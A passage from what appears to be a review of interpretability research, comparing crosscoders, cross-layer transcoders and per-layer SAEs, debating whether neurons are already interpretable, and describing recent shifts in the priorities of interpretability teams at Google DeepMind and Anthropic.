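|---|---|---|
| One crosscoder fits 18 layers better than 18 SAEs with the same total number of latents | Structure | Layers share much of their content, though features that merely persist could explain this |
| Skipping one late layer of Llama 3.1 70B barely changes the other late layers | Structure | Late layers may compute in parallel |
| CLT graphs stay smaller when PLTs also get skip connections | Structure | A better per-layer method removes only some of the repetition |
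| No CLT latent covers all twelve "during" prompts | Methods | Splitting survives the joining of layers |
| Absorption can occur with two perpendicular features at one site | Methods | It needs neither superposition nor several layers |
| Factorization improves crosscoders more than reading extra layers does | Methods | Easier training helps without wider coverage |
| A CLT learns a lookup table for the Boolean network | Methods | The penalty favours the wrong circuit even when the true one is simple |

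Some findings fit both views. Residualized SAEs improve on ordinary ones while keeping one dictionary per layer, which suggests that better methods help. But they work by removing what the layers share, and the structural view predicts this repetition. The MIT licence example favours neither view, because nobody knows which of the two graphs is right.

The structure of a model can also cause trouble within a single layer. For SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Shi and colleagues cite a fitted formula in which the unexplained share of the variance is

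$$0.186 + 2.708\, n^{-0.317}$$

where $n$ is the number of latents. At a million latents this gives about 22%, and 18.6% would remain however large the SAE became. Curved features, or features present to some degree on almost every token, could cause such a floor, because a few straight directions describe them poorly. The floor is an extrapolation beyond the sizes that anyone has trained. Features that span layers would not explain it, since an SAE only has to describe the vector at one site.

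Some researchers reject an assumption behind both views, that neurons are too tangled to study directly. In the informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. The last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, had almost no readable neurons. Ordinary improvements to the architecture made 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret, with no change in model size or training data.

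Shone and Dunlap (2026) similarly report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons in language models rarely add two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once, and that steering a model's behaviour with neurons works about as well as using trained methods.

This seems to conflict with the low interpretability scores that Ameisen and colleagues gave to neurons. The range of activations tested may explain part of the difference. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, neurons were about as readable as transcoder latents when the test used only their strongest activations, but clearly less readable over the full range.

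If neurons are mostly clean, dictionaries may be failing to solve a problem that models largely don't have. Features that span layers would still need explaining, because each neuron belongs to one layer. A feature that neurons in ten layers compute together is no easier to see in a list of neurons than in a set of PLTs. Shone and Dunlap also find that neurons write in an approximately fixed basis across layers, which should make it easier to match contributions from different layers. A concept could still drift by moving from one set of these directions to another.

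Meanwhile, two of the largest interpretability teams have turned away from seeking complete explanations. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues described this shift at Google DeepMind in December 2025. Anthropic's team had mainly aimed to decompose models into interpretable components and describe how these produce behaviour. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced that the team would put more weight on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

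Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their outputs may reveal less, and the team increasingly has to investigate why models misbehaved. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has also proved difficult, but that would be expected on either view of the dispute. The change may delay an answer, because Anthropic introduced both crosscoders and CLTs and is well placed to run the missing tests, such as training a large CLT twice from different seeds.
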